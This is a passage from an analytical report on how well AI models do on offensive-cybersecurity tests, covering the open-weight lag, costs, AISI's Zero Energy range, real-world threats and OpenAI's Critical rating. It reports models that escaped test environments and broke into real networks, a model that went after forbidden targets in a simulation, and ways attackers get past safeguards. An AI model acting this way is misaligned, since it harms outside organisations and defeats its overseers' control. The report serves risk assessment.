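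The choice of tests makes a much larger difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. It trailed by five months on AISI's short tasks, more than seven on AISI's network and eight across CAISI's five domains. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and some were private, so a developer could not have prepared for those.

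For hacking alone, the most direct evidence is CTF-Archive-Diamond, a test that CAISI built from 285 difficult CTF challenges. The table adds results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which also used ExploitBench. (Z.ai is the name Zhipu uses outside China.)

| Model | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 40.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 66% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48% | 38.1% |
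| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32% | not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | not reported |

DeepSeek's 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the tasks and inferred its results on the rest. The measured lag also depends on which closed model DeepSeek is compared with. It tied with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper version of a recent flagship. Comparing those two would give a very short lag, even though stronger closed models had reached the same level earlier.

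CAISI's separate rating for hacking put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. AISI found the same match. Over all subjects, GLM-5.2 was level only with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The hacking rating combines results that vary between tests, including CTF-Archive-Diamond, ExploitBench and two older tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench. On CTF-Archive-Diamond alone, GLM-5.2 was 7 points behind Opus 4.6, though chance could account for much of that difference.

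### What the same ability costs

Open-weight models can be much cheaper than the closed models they match. But AISI's cost figures for The Last Ones, such as $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 for Opus 4.5, are for runs of a fixed length, regardless of how much progress the model made. They therefore favour a cheap model that achieves little.

AISI made a fairer comparison on the short tasks, using only those that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. AISI did not buy access to the open-weight models from their developers, so the amounts it paid may differ from these figures.

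Much of DeepSeek's advantage disappears when the closed model is also a cheap one. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, again on tasks that both models solved, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, it cost between 53% less and 41% more. The advertised prices explain some of this variation:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
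|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the service has stored from an earlier request | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

An agent resends the record of its earlier steps to the model each time it acts, so most of the input in a long attempt is cached text. DeepSeek charges about a fifth as much as OpenAI for cached input, but more than twice as much for new input.

### Kimi K3's shortfall on exploits

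A month after GLM-5.2, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a far more capable model in general. UK AISI and CAISI nevertheless measured a large shortfall in their joint test:

| Result | Leading US models (average) | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws used to run the model's own code, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps of The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

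The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the more precise ExploitBench scores. CAISI, like Epoch AI, averages the steps completed, so the scores mean that Kimi K3 completed about 5 of the 16 steps per flaw on average and the American models about 12.

The 44-point shortfall probably doesn't reflect a very long lag. CAISI's rating put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. In CAISI's other ExploitBench runs, two closed models from April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, scored higher than Kimi K3. Closed models therefore probably passed Kimi K3's level between February and April, three to five months before its release in July. The estimate is rough because it combines results from two assessments, and GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score differed by 3 points between them. But a lag of a few months could produce a shortfall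 that large if the leading models improved very quickly in those months. AISI had called the improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 one of the largest it had seen, and had warned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat it.

The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten runs, while Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten that spring. If a single success is enough, Kimi K3 was about three months behind. Measured by success rate, it had not caught up with Mythos Preview, and the best closed models now complete the attack in six or seven of ten runs.

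Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found mixed results. Kimi K3 did well on short tasks. It was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen complete a CyScenarioBench scenario; closed models had begun to do so in early 2026. On FrontierCyber, where the targets are real products, it made progress but completed nothing. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with working reliably over a long task and turning partial progress into a finished attack.

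### The distillation hypothesis

The Decoder has suggested that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced help with attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but very little exploit development. A model trained on those answers could come close to Claude in most subjects but still be poor at building exploits. The government evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they measured abilities that an outsider collecting answers would rarely have seen.

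This explanation is plausible but untested. It relies on an accusation that Moonshot AI used Claude's answers, and even if it did, nobody outside the company knows how much they contributed. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) alleges more broadly that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Even if true, that would not establish what caused one model's score on one benchmark.

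If filtered answers were generally holding open-weight models back, the models should trail by more in hacking than in other subjects. The evidence conflicts. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026 and a longer lag in hacking. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 show the opposite, with a lag of four months in hacking and six overall.

There are also simpler explanations. Closed models differ widely at exploit development too, and distillation isn't needed to explain those differences. Developers can also train a model directly on exploit tasks, since software can check whether an attempt has worked. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, two months after GLM-5.2, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. That is close to the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which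 was announced about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. The GLM-5.3 figure is Zhipu's own, and its harness may have differed from CAISI's. If the figure is roughly right, the blocking of exploits did not hold Chinese developers back for long, if at all.

### Results from August to December 2026

On some tests, GLM-5.3 did not trail closed models. Zhipu reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. CyberGym is close to saturation and has many faulty tasks, so a 0.7-point lead is poor evidence that an open-weight model had overtaken the closed ones.

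Open-weight models still trailed on longer attacks. In October, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it was still behind the leading closed ones. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) liken the model to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer and argues for restricting such abilities, but they also cite a September CAISI assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models at hacking.

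Epoch AI's cyber index gives a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. It isn't entirely clear whether those months are counted back from August or from October, when *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described the matching closed models as those "from 6-7 months ago". Counting from August gives January or February, while counting from October gives March or April, in which case GLM-5.3 would have been only four or five months behind when it came out.

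The most recent government result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. It therefore trailed Mythos 5 by four months when it was released and by five when its weights were published. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, while open-weight models have become more capable.

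Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the numbers:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company network | Completed in 3 of 10 runs | Completed in 2 of 10 runs |
| A harder version of Doing Life | Completed once | Came close |
| Zero Energy | Not completed | Not completed |

With so few runs, these results can't show which model is better, and they are only moderate evidence that the two are equal. A model that completes 3 of 10 runs could have a true success rate below 10% or above 60%. The cyber ranges also had no human defenders.

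AISI puts the cost of a successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42 and gives no figure for Mythos 5. If $42 covers only the successful run, and failed runs cost about as much, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on Doing Life at 3 successes in 10 runs.

On Zero Energy, the lag is still growing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, announced in September, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra have both completed it, but AISI has reported no open-weight model that has. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If the lag stays at four to seven months, they would do so between April and July.

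## From a test score to a real threat

The fourth premise in the argument from scores to danger is that a model with a high test score could do harm in the real world. Besides the model's skill, harm depends on who can use the model, what they attack and how defenders react, and most cyber benchmarks leave out these other factors.

### What harm requires besides skill

For a model's hacking ability to cause damage, several conditions usually have to hold at once:

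- Someone who might misuse the model can get access to it, through the developer's service, an illegal reseller or a download of the weights.
- The model has no working safeguards, or the attacker gets round them.
- The attacker can reach a target with weaknesses that the model is able to exploit.
- The target's defenders don't stop the attack in time.
- Somebody wants to carry out the attack, or the model attacks a system that nobody told it to attack.
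- The attack costs less than the attacker expects to gain.

A benchmark score mainly indicates whether the model can exploit a target's weaknesses. If the evaluators publish costs, it also helps show whether an attack would be affordable.

A weaker model can be the more dangerous one if the other conditions favour it. In this invented example, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks with each of two models:

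| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 5% | 100% |
| Success rate if nobody defends the target | 90% | 30% |
| Share that defenders fail to stop | 20% | 20% |
| Successful attacks | 9 | 60 |

The closed model's success rate is three times as high, but it accounts for less than a sixth of the successful attacks. Real cases are more complicated, because a more skilled model may also be better at avoiding detection, and attackers who run into safeguards can rephrase their request or switch to another model.

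### The Zero Energy result

AISI's Zero Energy range comes closer than most tests to a well-defended target. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI planted a weak route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find its own way through.

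The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its security design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The network has separate corporate, management and research divisions. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that monitors individual machines for malicious activity.

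The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems. AISI told them only the objective, to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. No human helped them.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
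| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took about three times as long. Some news coverage compared the fastest time with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building it. AISI has not reported how long human attackers would need.

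Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, but they don't prove that the model never fails. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

AISI also found that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The range was new and had no published solution, so the models can't simply have recalled one from their training data.

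The result therefore supports the claim that the two Astra models, given only a goal, can find and carry out a long attack on a network that professionals designed to be secure, and can do so repeatedly for a few hundred dollars. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. Both models succeeded in every completed run, so their results on the range already differ only in time and cost.

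### What Zero Energy left out

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, as the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states. It used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. An ordinary customer would have had to get round those safeguards to repeat the test.

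Other features of the test made the attack easier or harder than one on a real company:

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| No security team monitored the network or responded | Easier |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Easier |
| AISI had turned off some Windows protections, which didn't work well in the simulation | Easier |
| The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier |
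| The models had no internet access | Harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Fewer ways in, but less to search |

The setup error matters most for interpreting the result. It let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the network's outer machines, and AISI accepts that they effectively started with a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one. AISI plans to test these abilities separately in the next version of the range by starting some runs outside the network and others from an existing foothold.

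One could also draw the opposite lesson from the mistake. Specialists built this network to be secure and the NCSC reviewed the design, yet it contained an error that helped the attacker. Networks that have grown over decades with less expert attention probably contain more such errors.

The lack of defenders is harder to dismiss. Software on the machines looked for malicious activity, but nobody investigated it or shut off the models' access. AISI therefore can't tell whether the models would have escaped notice, kept their access or caused serious damage on a live network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given an alert security team some time to react. But an attack at night or over a weekend might have finished before anyone looked.

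### Missing alarms make scores too high

Evaluators have known about this weakness for years. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (February 2025), Ghanem explained that CTF tasks were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring. AISI began to build its own ranges partly for this reason, and planned to include defensive tools in them. Software is easier to include than people, but a realistic test of detection needs a team, or a good imitation of one, that watches for hours and decides what to do.

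A small chance of detection at each step can greatly reduce the success rate of a long attack. If defenders have the same chance, d, of catching the attacker at each of n steps, and always stop an attack they detect, the attacker's chance of finishing is:

chance of finishing undetected = (1 − d)^n

For a model that could complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones every time without defenders, this gives:

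| Chance of detection per step | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing the attack | 72% | 52% | 19% | 3% |

These are illustrations, not measurements. Some steps are far easier to notice than others, and a team that misses one step may be more likely to miss the next. But the illustrations show how a model with a perfect score could still fail most of the time against a well-monitored network.

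A model can get better at hacking without getting much better at concealment. In Irregular's Atomic suite of short tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, it averaged 52%, against 51% for Sol. A score that combined these categories would have hidden how little evasion, an important skill, had improved.

Automated defence could also cut success rates, although the evidence comes mainly from companies that develop it. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration, when an automated defender responded to them. However, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that autonomous AI defence is not yet mature enough to rely on, so AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders in the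 short term.

### Limited tests and weak targets make scores too low

AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could have improved them, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Tests with tighter limits underestimate models' abilities more. The 50-million-token limit AISI used in its work on larger budgets would have cut off at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, since its median run used 73.1 million tokens.

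Booz Allen argues that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Evaluators keep conditions equal so that they can compare models fairly, but an attacker can tune a harness to one kind of target, use two models together or step in when the agent gets stuck.

A low score on a hard benchmark can also falsely reassure defenders, because many real targets are easy. FrontierCyber's toughest band and Zero Energy measure whether a model can defeat strong defences, but a criminal group that wants money can look for organisations with weak ones. A model that would fail every run of Zero Energy may still be good enough to help attack those organisations.

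A success rate also doesn't account for scale. A human team can attack only a few organisations at once, but an operator can run as many copies of an AI agent as they can pay for. At a median cost of $168 per success, model fees would hardly deter anyone. Even if defenders stopped nine attempts in ten, and each failure cost as much as a success, the fees would come to about $1,700 per successful attack. Getting unrestricted access to the model and making money from the attack without being caught would probably be larger obstacles.

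### The rise in recorded flaws

To check whether high scores mean anything in practice, Epoch AI looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. These totals may have grown since, because vulnerabilities often enter the public record some time after they are discovered.

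The organisations had begun to spend much more on the search, so a jump of this size at exactly the expected time may not mean that the model was far better at finding flaws. If spending also rose to 3.6 times its earlier level, for example, the number of flaws found per dollar would have stayed the same. Even that might represent some progress, since people tend to find the easy flaws first and the remaining ones cost more to find. Without comparable spending figures for earlier models, nobody can tell how much of the jump came from the model and how much from the extra spending.

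The partners' accounts support both explanations. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it found no entirely new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) in under three weeks. That estimate covers several models, including some from OpenAI, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview was exceptional. Some of the difference that partners did notice was in judging which flaws mattered. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both said that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide what to repair first.

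Most of this evidence is about defence. Owners who find flaws in their own software can repair them before anyone attacks. AISI staff similarly spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration errors in a test version of AISI's own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including a previously undiscovered one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

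Software makers repaired flaws at a record rate during the summer and autumn. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand in October. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws when the NCSC launched its annual review at the start of November. The models' skill at finding flaws was by then visible in the real world mainly as repairs.

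### Models that broke into real systems during tests

Several times in 2026, evaluators unintentionally tested models on outside companies. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most of them got in by basic means.

The Hugging Face incident in July was more serious. Booz Allen describes a model that found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. This is the clearest public example of a model attacking a target that nobody had prepared for it, using the skills that benchmarks measure.

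These incidents are strong evidence that the models can compromise some real systems, but weaker evidence of what an outsider could do with the models. They happened during security tests, in which evaluators often switch off safeguards and encourage the model to attack. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public service at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and safeguards on a public service wouldn't protect anyone from a model still being tested.

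They also complicate the condition that somebody must want an attack, because none of the evaluators had asked for a real break-in. OpenAI therefore plans both for people who misuse a model and for a model that takes unauthorised actions by itself. The second danger can arise inside the company before release. A capability score helps assess both dangers, but assessing the second also requires knowing how the model behaves under pressure. GPT-6 Astra is a far better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet only Sol went after the forbidden targets in OpenAI's simulation of the incident.

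### Attacks by criminals and states

Several reports describe deliberate attacks with AI, and they differ in how much of the attack they attribute to the model. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported what Booz Allen calls the first large-scale espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen says humans step in only at critical decision points in such intrusions. Those decisions may matter a great deal, because choosing a target and deciding what to steal can determine how much damage an attack does.

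Booz Allen also mentions reports that suspected Chinese state actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. The attackers' identity and the tools' role are less certain in this case.

Later in the autumn, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers have adopted agent software designed for authorised security testing. Artex, the most prominent example, was reportedly used against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

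According to the NCSC, the agents used in these attacks worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from their failures at once and cost little to run. None of the weaknesses in the attacks were new, and the agents' tools gave attackers no ability that a typical criminal would have lacked. The agents were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be quieter. It believes ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

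These observations fit with the lack of a surge in exploitation earlier in the autumn, because the increase that the NCSC describes comes from attacks on neglected systems rather than from finding new flaws in heavily tested software. Better reporting could account for part of the increase, since organisations may now be more likely to recognise an AI agent in their records.

According to the NCSC, attackers combine the agent software with "cheap, capable open models" or with access bought from illegal resellers. The first suggests that the models used in real attacks often don't have the highest scores. The second shows that attackers can get around a closed model's restrictions by buying access, as well as by writing a clever prompt. The NCSC doesn't attribute the increase to any particular model, so the increase can't show whether individual models' scores predict harm.

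NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that, in the longer term, AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The agency still responded to the Zero Energy result on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

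### How OpenAI reached its "Critical" rating

Developers can't wait for evidence of harm before they decide how to release a model, so they use test results to place it at a risk level. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. For cybersecurity, the top level is "Critical" and the one below it is "High". A model is Critical if it meets either of two criteria:

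1. It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many hardened, real and important systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
2. It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

"Hardened" means that engineers have strengthened the system against attack. Neither criterion includes a benchmark score, a parameter count or an amount of training compute, so OpenAI's staff have to judge whether the results, taken together, show the ability described.

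GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models had reached the High level. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra because of its strong results in preliminary tests. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

The model's perfect score on ExploitBench was part of the evidence, but that benchmark starts from known flaws, so the score alone couldn't satisfy the first criterion. In OpenAI's newer version of the test, the model found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit. OpenAI's experts also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, one of which gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

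Outsiders could dispute whether this meets the first criterion, which requires success against "many" hardened systems, because OpenAI has published detailed claims about only a few. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets but still concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Irregular and OpenAI may differ mostly about how strongly a target must be defended to count as hardened.

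The Zero Energy result, published three months after the rating, is relevant to the second criterion. AISI thinks it supports OpenAI's rating because the models, given only a general goal, devised and completed a new attack on a hardened target. The models' unintended head start and the disabled protections weaken this support somewhat. But a model needs to meet only one criterion, and together the two sets of results strongly support the rating.

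A Critical rating describes what a model can do before OpenAI takes its safeguards into account. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite this rating. It had delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened its protections, then judged the remaining risk low enough to release the model. At first, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

One of the new protections was training the model to refuse more reliably. On a set of jailbreak tests, which use requests designed to get round a model's restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

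OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers that block exchanges and monitoring that can expose repeated attempts. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The success of these measures determines how much of the capability AISI measured is available to criminals, but neither Zero Energy nor ExploitBench tests them.

### Why a parameter threshold would sort models differently

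A regulator might prefer a simpler rule, such as strict controls on every model above a certain number of parameters. Outsiders couldn't apply it to GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size. According to Thesis9, OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity. If Sol has fewer parameters, a threshold set between their sizes would also place strict controls on Astra but not on Sol, despite their equal rating.

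Among open-weight models, whose sizes are public, a size threshold can exempt the more capable model. A threshold of 100 billion total parameters would exempt Qwen3.8-27B and cover Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, but the smaller model did better on CyberGym both before and after Li and colleagues trained the two for security work. Raising the threshold to a trillion would exempt both Qwen models and cover Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 is weak at building exploits.

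Extra training can also improve a model's hacking ability without changing its size, as it did for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. If someone tests the model again, that improvement can change its status under a capability threshold, but not under a parameter threshold.

A developer knows a model's parameter count before training begins, and checking it takes almost no time. Zero Energy, by contrast, took five months to build, and two models had beaten it by the time AISI published its first results. Capability tests can also miss abilities if the budget is too small or the harness too weak. A regulator could therefore use size as one of several reasons to test a model, as some companies already use training compute. But using size as a substitute for testing would exempt some capable small models and spend effort on large ones that are poor at hacking.
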